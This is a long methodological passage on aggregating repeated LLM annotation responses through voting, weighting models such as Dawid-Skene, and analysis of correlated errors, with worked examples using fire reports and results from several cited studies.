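Requiring three votes gives the fewest errors overall. But someone who screens the news for fires to follow up by phone might require only two, since a needless call does little harm. Someone who publishes a list of companies whose fires injured workers might require four. Real errors are not independent, so the researcher has to use items with known labels to estimate the actual error rates.

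Jain and colleagues show that a majority vote can perform badly when the models share a bias. Human experts had found about 7.5% of the feedback invalid. Most of the 14 models recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but under 25% of the invalid feedback, so the majority usually approved invalid items too. A rule that needed 8 of the 14 votes caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. The researchers then tried a minority veto, which rejects an item if a set number of models vote to reject it. When that number was four, the rule caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

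This is a modest improvement. At those rates, 1,000 pieces of feedback would include 75 invalid ones, of which the veto would catch 23. It would also reject 42 of the 925 valid ones, so nearly two thirds of its rejections would be wrong. The veto is much better at estimating the overall share of invalid feedback, because the 52 misses and 42 false alarms nearly cancel out. Its largest error in estimating a model's share of valid feedback was 2.8 points, against 4.8 for the majority. The veto could therefore be used to measure how good a model's feedback is, but probably not to remove the bad feedback.

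The 14 models unanimously approved more than a quarter of the invalid items, so no voting threshold would have caught those. The researchers also needed human labels to find that four votes worked best. That number doesn't carry over to repeated responses from one model, because the votes came from 14 different models, most of them now well out of date.

Requiring a supermajority leaves some items without a label. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* required at least four of five responses to agree. It recorded texts that fell short as "not sure if distortion" when at least one response had found no distortion, and as "not sure which distortion" otherwise. These two categories are more useful than a single "uncertain" category because they separate doubt about whether a distortion is present from doubt about which kind it is.

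The number of unlabelled texts depended heavily on the model. With the prompt that asked for at most two labels, GPT-4 at temperature 0.5 left 92 of 2,530 texts in the two categories, and GPT-4o at 0.7 left 397. Before training classifiers, the researchers removed every text that was ambiguous under either of their two prompts, which was a quarter of the dataset for GPT-4o at 0.7. The remaining texts are presumably easier than average, so accuracy on them is a poor guide to accuracy on the removed texts.

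### When votes are missing or blank

The program should count "cannot tell" like any other label but exclude refusals and unreadable responses from the vote. Otherwise, a report that the model often refuses to discuss would look the same as an unclear one. Because some responses may be excluded, the researcher has to choose between requiring a fixed number of votes and requiring a share of the usable votes. If only three of five responses are usable and all three are "yes", the label fails a rule that requires four "yes" votes but passes one that requires 80% of the usable votes. The researcher should also set a minimum number of usable votes.

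Jain and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried requiring 10 of 14 votes to accept feedback as valid. With complete data, this rule rejects an item when at least five models object. But if nine models approve, three object and two responses are missing, the rule also rejects the item because it is one vote short of ten. Treating missing votes as objections made the rule less accurate because few items were invalid. Missing data hardly affected the minority veto, which counts only actual objections.

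Blank answers are harder to handle when they could mean either that the text has no answer or that the model failed to find it. In *KohakuRAG*, Yeh, Ku and colleagues (2026) describe a system that answers technical questions from 32 documents and leaves a response blank if it finds too little evidence. It drops blank responses before the vote, so the final answer is blank only if every response is. With nine responses per question, dropping blanks raised the score from 0.882 to 0.894, where 1 is perfect. Voting itself helped far more, raising the score from 0.799 for a single response to 0.882. The test had only 41 questions, so the gain from dropping blanks equals about half a question.

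Dropping blanks made sense there because unnecessary blanks were the system's most common error. The same rule would be dangerous for the fire question because four "cannot tell" responses and one "yes" would produce the label "yes". A researcher should drop such answers only after checking a sample and finding that most of them are wrong.

Failures also tend to cluster on the hardest items. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models could fill schemas from 35 PDF documents, with one attempt per model and document. Only 107 of the 210 attempts produced valid output, and 41 returned nothing. In the valid outputs, 72.9% of fields were correct. Counting every field in a failed attempt as wrong lowered the figure to 4.6%.

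Neither number alone describes the models well. The 4.6% is so low mainly because one schema for financial filings had 369 fields, accounted for 84% of everything scored, and never produced a valid output. Without it, the figure is 28.0%. The 72.9% overstates performance because, as Ferguson and colleagues point out, the successful attempts were mostly the easier ones. Anyone who discards failures before voting will get a similarly inflated figure, and should report alongside it how many items received a label.

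Whether repeating a request helps depends on why it failed. Of the 103 failures, 31 were due to trailing commas, which a program can repair. Another 20 occurred because Anthropic's interface rejected documents of more than 100 pages, and repeating those requests would not have helped. For long documents or large schemas, it is better to split the document or ask for fewer fields at a time. In this test, the number of valid outputs fell from 107 to 77 with the providers' structured output modes, which force a response to follow the schema, partly because the providers rejected some schemas as too complex. Newer models probably do better on all of this, but a few documents are enough to check.

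### Numbers, dates, lists and free text

Counting votes is simple for categories, because two responses either match or don't. For other fields, the researcher must first decide what counts as the same answer.

| Field | How to make responses comparable | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Map spelling variants to the permitted values | Most votes |
| Number | Convert words and units | Most votes for a figure stated in the text; median for an estimate |
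| Date | Convert to one format | Most votes for the whole date |
| List | Match the items across responses | A separate vote on each item |
| Free text | Group passages that make the same claim | Most votes for a group, then one wording from it |

If three responses give the number of injured people as 4, 4 and 9, the most common value is 4, while the average is 5.7, which no response gave and which cannot be a number of people. The median is better when the model has to estimate something, such as the cost of the damage, because exact matches are then rare and one extreme estimate barely changes the median. Ferguson and colleagues score counts by exact match but allow amounts to differ slightly, and the same distinction works for deciding whether two responses agree. They also distinguish a field that is explicitly empty from one that is missing from the output. An empty field counts as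 a vote for "the report gives no number", and a missing field is not counted.

The program should count votes for whole dates rather than for days and months separately. If the responses are 27 February, 28 February, 30 January and 30 March, the most common month is February and the most common day is 30, so separate votes would produce 30 February. The program can turn "Tuesday" into a date if it has the publication date, but it should not turn "March 2026" into 1 March 2026.

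When each response is a list, every possible item gets its own yes-or-no vote. On one text in *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, all five responses from GPT-4 included personalisation (taking undue blame), three included fortune telling and two included emotional reasoning. A majority rule would keep personalisation and fortune telling, but the four-vote rule kept only personalisation. A high threshold therefore shortens lists and may remove real items that are easy to overlook.

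Free-text responses must be matched before their votes can be counted, because two responses almost never use the same words. *AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) presents AudAgent, a tool that turns a company's privacy policy into a list of the data it collects, with the conditions for collecting, using, sharing and keeping each type. Four different models each produce a list. The tool groups entries that the models took from the same passage of the policy, treating them as equivalent, and keeps the groups with at least three votes.

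The passage is a good basis for matching entries because it doesn't depend on how a model words its answer. It works less well when models divide the text differently. For OpenAI's policy, Gemini and DeepSeek combined information from security partners and information from public sources into one entry, while other models listed them separately. The vote threshold can also remove correct entries. Only DeepSeek found the policy's category for temporary chats, which appears in the section on how long the company keeps data, so the category received one vote and was removed.

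Two responses can also use the same passage to support different claims. From the sentence about smoke inhalation in the fire report, one response might extract "two workers treated for smoke inhalation" and another "two workers burned". These should not count as votes for the same claim, so a second check has to compare the content. If a language model does the comparison, a person should review a sample of its matches.

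### A report on two fires

Voting on each field separately can combine details from different events. Suppose a report describes two fires. The one on Monday in Leeds injured 4 people, and the one on Tuesday in York injured 9. The researcher asks for the day, place and number injured, and gets three responses:

| | Day | Place | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | Monday | Leeds | 4 |
| Response 2 | Monday | York | 9 |
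| Response 3 | Tuesday | Leeds | 9 |
| Field-by-field vote | Monday | Leeds | 9 |

The combined record describes neither fire and appears in none of the responses. It still looks correct, because every field has a vote share of two thirds and the record passes every format check.

The alternative is to treat each response as one record and count identical records. Here that gives three different records with one vote each. The vote doesn't identify Response 1 as the correct answer, but the program can detect the tie and send the item to a person. Choosing the response that agrees most with the others doesn't help, because each response matches each of the other two in exactly one field.

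Whole-record voting becomes impractical as the number of fields grows. If a response gives the most common value 95% of the time in each of ten independent fields, it gives the most common value in all ten only 60% of the time. With 20 fields, this falls to 36%. A reasonable compromise is to vote as a unit on fields that identify an event or only make sense in combination, such as day, place and number injured, and separately on fields that apply to the whole document, such as the newspaper's name.

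Yeh and colleagues tested a version of this choice with a system that returns an answer and a list of sources. Voting on the two separately scored 0.889 with 15 responses. Voting on the answer and then taking sources only from the responses that gave it scored 0.892, a difference well within chance. The second method is still preferable because it never cites a source that led only to a rejected answer.

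For the two fires, fixing the question is better. The codebook entry for the injury label covers only the first fire in a report, which would have made Leeds the only correct choice. If the researcher wants every fire, they can use a first set of requests to ask only for a list of the fires with their days and places, and take a vote on which ones to keep. In a second set, they can name one fire at a time, for example "the fire in Leeds on Monday", and ask how many people it injured. If the five responses are 4, 4, 9, 4 and 4, the vote now removes the stray 9 from York.

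This takes 15 requests instead of 5 for a report with two fires. Asking for all the events in a single response takes fewer requests, but the program must then match the events across responses. It should match them by day and place, not by position in the list, because one response may list the York fire first and another may list it second. Ferguson and colleagues use a language model to match list items for scoring, and report which items have no match. A wrong match would mix the two fires again.

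### Giving some votes more weight

A simple vote treats all voters as equally good. If their accuracies are known, their errors are independent, and there are two labels on which they err equally often, the best weight for each vote is:

weight = ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

A voter who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the better voter outweighs five of the weaker ones combined. But five responses from the same model to the same prompt all have the same expected accuracy, so they get equal weights and the weighted vote is the same as the ordinary vote. Weights can help only if the votes come from different models, prompts or people.

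The annotators' accuracies are usually unknown. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate them from the votes alone, for medical records with no true answer available. Their model gives each annotator a confusion matrix, which is a table of the probability of each answer for each true label. The matrix can represent an annotator who rarely misses an injury but often reports one that isn't there.

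The calculation starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the share of votes for each label, and then repeats two steps. Write *P*(*i*, *k*) for the current probability that item *i* has the true label *k*. The M-step updates how common each label is and how each annotator *m* behaves:

share of label *k* = average of *P*(*i*, *k*) over all items

rate at which *m* answers *j* when the truth is *k* = (sum of *P*(*i*, *k*) over the items that *m* labelled *j*) / (sum of *P*(*i*, *k*) over all items that *m* labelled)

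The E-step uses these figures to update the labels:

*P*(*i*, *k*) ∝ share of label *k* × product, over all annotators, of the rate at which each gives its actual answer on item *i* when the truth is *k*

The program rescales the results so that they add up to 1 for each item, and stops when the numbers no longer change.

Suppose the probabilities of "yes" add up to 300 over 1,000 fire reports, and to 270 over the reports that model A labelled "yes". The M-step then estimates that 30% of the reports involve injuries and that A answers "yes" on 270/300, or 90%, of those. Suppose it also estimates that A answers "yes" on 5% of the reports without injuries, and that models B and C each answer "yes" on 60% of the reports with injuries and 40% of those without. If A answers "yes" on a report and B and C answer "no", the E-step compares 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0432 for "yes" with 0.7 × 0.05 ×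 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0126 for "no". The probability of "yes" is 0.0432 / (0.0432 + 0.0126), or 77%, although "no" won the vote.

The votes alone can't show whether the annotators are mostly right, or mostly wrong with the labels swapped, because both fit the data equally well. The version in *SkillAggregation* (2024) therefore starts every annotator at an accuracy between 50% and 100%. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which combines just two language models, uses 400 human labels to set the starting values. This is sensible because when two models disagree, their votes don't show which one is wrong.

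The Dawid–Skene model also assumes that votes are independent given the true label, meaning that once the label is known, one response gives no further information about the next. This is doubtful for different LLMs, which often share training data, and much more so for repeated responses from one LLM. For the earlier LLM that missed the same 12 smoke-inhalation cases every time, the calculation would start from unanimous votes, estimate the LLM's accuracy as 100% instead of 88%, and stop.

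Shared errors can reverse a label. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three annotators, two of which nearly always agree for reasons unrelated to the truth. Even with the correct error rates for each annotator, a calculation that assumes the annotators are independent gives the opposite label from one that accounts for the dependence between those two.

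The same assumption underlies a formula that Zheng and colleagues give for confidence in a vote. By this formula, if four models are each right 80% of the time and three of them accept an entry, the entry has a 94% chance of being correct. They acknowledge that this applies less well to repeated responses from one model. They also ran Gemini 2.5 Flash four times on Anthropic's privacy policy at a temperature of 2.0. The runs matched an average of 7.25 of the 10 entries that the four-model vote had kept, so single runs were incomplete even at a high temperature. They did not take a vote across the four runs, so the test doesn't show how well one would have done.

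*BayesPath* (2026) adapts Dawid–Skene to a single model that labels each microscope slide of tissue several times, each time from a different view. It tempers the probabilities, which generally means that the votes count for less than independent votes would. The method found the model's main confusions, such as mistaking heart tissue for muscle, without any human labels. The different views probably helped, because they made it possible for the model's labels for the same slide to differ. Sending the same request about a short news report five times leaves less room for the answers to differ.

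When the voters do differ, the evidence on weighting is mixed. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid–Skene for models with different patterns of error. de-Marcos and colleagues chose a simple majority for their eleven models, citing earlier studies in which a simple majority did better with 10 to 20 fairly accurate annotators. The scores from a weighted majority vote also need checking before anyone reads them as probabilities, because *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) found that a standard correction for overconfidence did not fix them.

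*Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to voters that often abstain. Users write labelling functions, short programs that each return a label or abstain. One might return "yes" if a report contains "treated for smoke inhalation" and abstain otherwise. From the outputs, Snorkel's label model estimates how often each function votes, how accurate it is and which functions tend to agree, and gives each item a probability for each label. Snorkel then trains a classifier on those probabilities. Estimating the accuracies improved the classifiers by an average of 5.81% over unweighted votes, though Ratner and colleagues also identify conditions in which a simple majority does just as well.

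Snorkel models the links between labelling functions because near-copies would otherwise count twice. Entering five responses from one language model as five separate functions creates this problem, and its responses could outvote several accurate rules. It is safer to take the majority vote of the five responses first and enter the resulting label as a single function.

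## Which errors voting removes and which it keeps

Voting removes occasional errors but reinforces a wrong answer if the model gives it most often. The benefit therefore depends on how the errors are spread across the items, which cannot be inferred from the accuracy of single responses.

### When every item is equally hard

Suppose a question has two possible labels, and each response is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others. The majority of three responses is correct if all three are correct, which has probability *p*³, or if exactly two are. The wrong response can then be the first, second or third, and each case has probability *p*²(1 − *p*). The majority is therefore correct with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is 0.896 when *p* is 0.8.

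The same reasoning works for any odd number of responses *k*. There are C(*k*, *j*) ways to choose which *j* of them are correct, and the voted label is correct when *j* is more than half of *k*:

chance of a correct voted label = sum, over every *j* above *k*/2, of C(*k*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*k* − *j*)

This formula underlies a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. According to the summary in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), a majority's accuracy rises towards certainty as voters are added, if each voter does better than chance and votes independently. With two labels, "better than chance" means *p* is above 0.5. If *p* is below 0.5, the formula gives an accuracy that falls towards zero as votes are added, and if *p* is exactly 0.5, the accuracy does not change.

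Repeated requests to one LLM nearly meet the independence condition for any single item, because each response is a separate draw from the same probabilities. But they usually fail the condition that the model must be right more than half the time on every item.

### When some items are harder than others

For example, a model might often fail to count smoke inhalation as an injury. Suppose each response has a 0.9 chance of being correct on 80% of the fire reports, and a 0.3 chance on the other 20%, where smoke inhalation is the only injury. Applying the formula to each group separately and then averaging over all the reports gives the accuracy for the whole dataset. The last column shows the result of using the average chance, 0.78, for every report instead.

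| Votes per report | Easy reports | Hard reports | All reports | Prediction from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.216 | 0.821 | 0.876 |
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.163 | 0.826 | 0.926 |
| 11 | 0.9997 | 0.078 | 0.815 | 0.981 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0 | 0.800 | 1 |

Accuracy peaks at five votes and then falls, because accuracy on the easy reports can barely improve further while accuracy on the hard ones keeps dropping. Going from five votes to eleven takes more than twice as many responses and makes the labels about one percentage point less accurate. The accuracy predicted from the average is ten points too high at five votes, and the gap widens with more votes.

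With unlimited votes, the voted label for each item is the model's most probable answer. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, show that the result for each question is then fixed, either right or wrong. Accuracy therefore equals the share of items on which the correct label is the most probable one, which here is 80%. When there are more than two labels, the most probable one can have a probability below one half. A correct label with a probability of 0.4 eventually wins against two wrong ones with 0.3 each, but loses to a single wrong one with 0.6.

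The hard reports also make unanimous votes less trustworthy. In this example, all five responses agree on about half of the reports, and 6.6% of those unanimous labels are wrong. If every report had the average 0.78 chance of a correct response, only 0.2% of unanimous labels would be wrong.

### Correlated votes

Although the responses to any one report are independent, their errors are correlated across the dataset. A response picked at random is wrong 22% of the time. But if one response to a report is wrong, the report is probably a hard one, and the next response to it is wrong 48% of the time. The correlation *r* between the errors of two responses to the same report is 0.34, where 0 would mean that an error in one made an error in the other no more likely, and 1 that the two were always right or wrong together.

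Researchers often convert *r* into an effective number of votes. Scale each vote's error to have a variance of 1. The average of *n* independent errors then has a variance of 1/*n*, while the average of *k* errors with a correlation of *r* between every pair has a variance of (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes whose average would vary just as much:

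effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Five votes on the fire reports count as 2.1 effective votes, and adding more votes cannot raise that number above 1/*r*, which is about 3. The earlier model missed the same 12 smoke-inhalation cases every time, so its *r* is 1 and any number of its votes counts as one.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula for effective votes describes the averaging of standardised errors, and that it applies directly to raw errors only if every voter's errors have the same variance. Even then, it describes how much an average varies, and a majority vote is not an average. A result of "2.1 effective votes" therefore doesn't show that the majority vote is as accurate as about two independent votes.

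A second dataset makes the difference clear. Suppose the model is always right on 54% of the items and has a 0.52 chance of being right on the rest. The average chance is again 0.78 and *r* is again about a third, so five votes again count as 2.1. But they give an accuracy of 0.787 instead of 0.826. With unlimited votes the accuracy reaches 1 instead of 0.8, because the model slightly favours the correct label on every hard item. (It would take roughly 1,700 votes per item to get 95% of those right, so this is little comfort in practice.)

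Turning a correlation into an accuracy requires an assumption about how difficulty varies between items. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, make one for votes from different models. In their version, each model has a hidden score on each item, and it errs when the score falls below a threshold. Part of the score is common to all the models and part belongs to the individual model, and both parts follow a normal distribution. With more and more models, the individual parts cancel out. The majority is then wrong whenever the common part is low enough to make each model more likely wrong than right. If every model has an accuracy of α and every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, this happens with probability:

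error floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If each model is right 80% of the time, the floor is 0.4% when ρ is 0.1, 12.8% when it is 0.55 and 18.8% when it is 0.9. At 0.9, even an unlimited number of models would remove only about 6% of the errors a single model makes. Turkmen and colleagues measured an average ρ of 0.55 among 12 models on medical exam questions, and 0.90 on judging whether film reviews are positive or negative. They derived the floor for the best possible rule, so no other way of combining the votes can get below it.

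The result assumes two equally common labels, equally accurate models and the same correlation for every pair of models. Here ρ is the correlation between hidden scores, which is different from the *r* in the effective-votes formula. For models with 80% accuracy, a ρ of 0.55 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.33. The fire reports had almost the same *r*, but the limit there was 20% errors instead of 12.8%. The limit therefore depends on the assumed pattern of difficulty as well as on the correlation.

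### Agreement on wrong answers in reasoning tests

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 repeated LLM responses collected by 53 people on a graduate computer science course. Each person wrote their own prompts and collected 50 responses per question at temperature 1. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. The 394 questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers.

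Ding measured how well the vote share predicted whether the majority answer was correct. The rank correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 over twelve sets of results. The sets cover eight combinations of model, prompt type and test, because three groups of participants tested mini without telling it to reason step by step. All twelve correlations were reliably above zero, so majority answers with a higher vote share were more likely to be correct, but vote share was a weak guide, and weakest for the largest model. The table gives the results on GPQA, where each entry is one participant's 50 responses to one question. The first row for mini comes from the group that also tested GPT-4.1.

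| Model | Average vote share | Majority correct | Entries with a share of 0.8 or more | Majority wrong in those entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 0.79 | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 gave more consistent responses than mini but was no more accurate. When at least 80% of its responses agreed, the majority was wrong 48% of the time (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%). The implied error rate for the other entries is about 65%. Accepting every answer with a high vote share would have kept most of the errors.

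Many of these errors recurred across participants who had written different prompts. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every participant who asked GPT-4.1 the question got a wrong answer with a high vote share, though each question went to only 2.5 participants on average. Some of the agreement came from the position of the options, because the models rarely chose option D, whatever it contained. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, though the size of the drop is uncertain with so few questions.

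A smaller check with three of Anthropic's models gave similar results. Claude Opus 4.7's majority answer had a vote share of at least 0.8 on 88% of 48 GPQA questions, and it was wrong on 36% of those. The majority answer of the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on only 20% of its high-agreement questions. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions they both got wrong, compared with about 5 expected by chance. All four models failed on 6 of the 46 questions they had in common. Ding thinks a few GPQA questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct, which would make the models look worse than they are.

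The participants didn't record which version of each model they used. Ding repeated part of the test on 48 questions with a known version, and again found that GPT-4.1's repeated answers agreed with each other more than mini's did at the same accuracy. The GPT-4.1 models date from April 2025, and Ding did not study OpenAI's reasoning models, so the exact rates are of limited use for current models.

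Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, reanalysed Ding's data to find out how much of the agreement on wrong answers needs a special explanation. They modelled each response as an independent draw from fixed answer probabilities for its question. For each set of 50 responses with a wrong majority, they estimated these probabilities from the other sets for the same question, simulated new responses, and compared the vote shares in the simulated wrong majorities with the real ones.

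The simulation with fixed probabilities reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. Differences between the participants' prompts may account for the rest, because a simulation that let the probabilities vary between sets produced more agreement on AIME than was observed. Zhang and colleagues also ran five models with downloadable weights, using one fixed prompt format and 32 responses per set. For these models, the simulation with fixed probabilities reproduced essentially all of the agreement on both tests.

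This supports the model behind the fire-report example. An LLM's stable preference for one wrong answer to a question is enough to explain most unanimous errors. Zhang and colleagues do not identify the source of this preference. It could be a common misconception in the training data, a tempting option or something else, and the votes look the same in each case.

Stable preferences also explain how voting can harm most items while raising average accuracy. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* compares a single response from each of two small models with a majority vote over 64 responses, on all 198 GPQA Diamond questions.

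| Model | One response | Vote of 64 | Questions on which voting lowered the chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2% | 36.9% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.3% | 31.3% | 65.7% |

If Qwen answers a question correctly 30% of the time and most of its other responses choose the same wrong option, the majority vote of 64 responses is correct close to 0% of the time. If it answers a question correctly 60% of the time, the majority vote is correct close to 100% of the time. Losses were more common than gains, but the gains were larger. The worst-affected question lost 47 percentage points for Qwen, while a few gained as many as 66. The vote share did little to distinguish the questions that lost accuracy from those that gained it. Among the questions with the highest vote shares, Qwen's majority was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's 28.6%. Llama is a weak example because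 guessing would score 25%.

These are all reasoning tests, so their error rates do not transfer directly to annotation. GPQA's wrong options are designed to be plausible, and the models in these studies got about half or more of the questions wrong. Fire reports are not written to mislead, and a current model will read most of them correctly. But the cause of the errors also applies to annotation, since a model can have a stable preference for the wrong label on a report.

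Better models make fewer errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors may be stable. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* cites a test in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. Around 60% of their errors came with at least 80% agreement across reworded versions of the question, and in most of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

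### Eleven models on standard text datasets

Results on ordinary text classification are much better. De-Marcos and colleagues tested their vote across eleven models on 1,000 items from each of four public datasets that already had human labels. The tasks were to sort news stories by topic (AG News), encyclopedia entries by the kind of thing they describe (DBpedia-14), film reviews by sentiment (IMDb), and citations in scientific papers by their purpose (SciCite). Each model gave one response per item.

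| Dataset | Labels | Median model | Vote of eleven | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 86.2% | 87.4% | 91.3% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| DBpedia-14 | 14 | 97.1% | 98.5% | 98.7% (GPT-5.1) |
| IMDb | 2 | 94.4% | 95.2% | 96.1% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| SciCite | 3 | 73.8% | 78.4% | 81.6% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

The majority vote of eleven models matched the human labels closely on two datasets and fairly well on the others. It beat the median model on every dataset but never beat the best one. It trailed the best model by nearly four points on AG News, while the gap on DBpedia-14 was within the margin of error.

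The best model for a dataset is hard to identify. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best on AG News and SciCite but among the worst on the other two datasets, where the vote beat it by about ten and five points. Agreement with the majority wouldn't have identified the best model either. On AG News, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the voted labels less often than nine of the other ten models because it was right on many items where most of them were wrong. Without human labels for at least a sample of items, the vote is a reasonable way to avoid choosing a bad model.

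The models may also have seen these datasets during training. IMDb dates from 2011, AG News and DBpedia-14 from 2015, and SciCite from 2019. All four are public and widely used, and the DBpedia-14 texts come from Wikipedia, a common source of training data. de-Marcos and colleagues suggest that plentiful training data may help explain why the models agreed so well on the easier tasks, but they did not test this.

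Exposure could have let the models memorise individual labels or learn the datasets' conventions. Models that had memorised labels would look more accurate than they would be on new texts, and would agree with each other more often than they would there. The 87.4% on AG News makes wholesale memorisation unlikely, since the models would then have made few errors. It is harder to rule out that they learned conventions, such as whether a story about a technology company's profits belongs under business or technology, which would not help a researcher with a new codebook. SciCite is probably the best guide of the four datasets to a task that needs interpretation, and the vote was wrong on more than one in five of its items.

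de-Marcos and colleagues also point out that they tested only clean, English-language benchmark texts, and that the human labels contain errors of their own. The fairest test for a new project is a set of documents published after the models' training data ends, labelled by people who have never seen the models' answers.

### How much a change of model helps

Five responses from one model all have that model's preferences. Replacing some of them with responses from another company's model may not remove an error, because different models often give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice answers. The HuggingFace leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong on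 a HuggingFace question, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if their errors were random. On Helm, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random errors.

Using models from different companies helps, but only a little. On HuggingFace, two models matched on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs if they came from the same company, and 7.6 points more often if they had the same underlying architecture. Together, these figures suggest that replacing one of two closely related models with an unrelated one would lower the rate of matching wrong answers from about 54% to 40%, still three times the rate expected by chance.

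Accuracy can affect how similar two models' errors are more than whether the models come from the same company. On Helm, sharing a company raised the rate at which errors matched by only 2.2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average had a rate 13.5 points higher than two average models. A researcher who picks the best model from each of several companies will therefore get more similar errors than the variety of companies suggests. Part of this similarity may come from questions with a wrong answer key, where good models would all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

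Errors that models share also distort results when LLM labels are used as the reference for testing another model. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others and found that this inflated the scores of less accurate models, because the grader marked shared errors as correct. The effect was often largest for models from the grader's own company.

When a question has only two labels, wrong answers always match, so the benefit of voting depends on whether the models fail on the same items. Kohli tested this with nine models from seven families, on a task with three labels: one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine models were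 wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The models gave a unanimous label to 319 items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong.

The vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%. Kohli calculated that nine independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On two further datasets, the vote was 6.5 and 2.5 points less accurate than the best model. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature to 0.5 left the effective number of votes almost unchanged, and asking for reasoning lowered it to 1.94. The three pairs of models with the most similar errors all came from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise found that ten models with downloadable weights counted as 3.51 votes, and that neither model family nor prompt style explained the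 shared errors.

Kohli deliberately included many items on which the human annotators had disagreed. When 45 people choose one label and 40 choose another, a model that picks the less popular one has hardly made an error in the usual sense. This could explain some of the overlap, but probably not most of it, because the nine models still counted as only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed.

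Voting did much better in a commercial labelling task with a similar number of effective votes. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) checked facts about products at Amazon, such as whether a description supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. They used seven models with three prompts each, which gave 21 votes per product for "correct", "incorrect" or "unknown". The average correlation was 0.36, so the 21 votes counted as only 2.6 effective votes. The majority vote still agreed with the final labels on 95.0% of the 12,726 products, and none of the 21 combinations of model and prompt did better on its own. An expert reviewed 100 of the unanimous labels and overturned none, although with a sample that small, up to about 3% of the unanimous labels could still be wrong.

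The 95.0% is somewhat too high. Scarinci and colleagues accepted a label without human review whenever the vote agreed with the one their text generator had assigned, so the vote partly determined which labels counted as correct. The task was also clearer than Kohli's, since the generator had written many of the descriptions to support or contradict a given fact. Even so, the two studies confirm that labels can be good when the number of effective votes is low. A low number means that adding votes of the same kind will not improve the labels much.

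Scarinci and colleagues also found that a vote among three models with one prompt each was right on 91.8% of products, compared with 89.9% for a vote among three prompts on one model. This is a useful gain for the same number of requests, but it depends on the added models being about as good as the first. In Kohli's test, removing a model raised the accuracy of the vote in six cases out of nine. On multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an accuracy of 84.3% for a vote of 15 models and 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

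Mixing models works best when they make different errors. Suppose two models each give the correct label 45% of the time and one particular wrong label the other 55%. If both give the same wrong label, it is the most common label in any mixture of the two. If their wrong labels differ, an equal mixture gives the correct label 45% of the time and each wrong one only 27.5%, so the correct label wins even though neither model favours it. With only two possible labels, a mixture can favour the correct one only if at least one of the models does.

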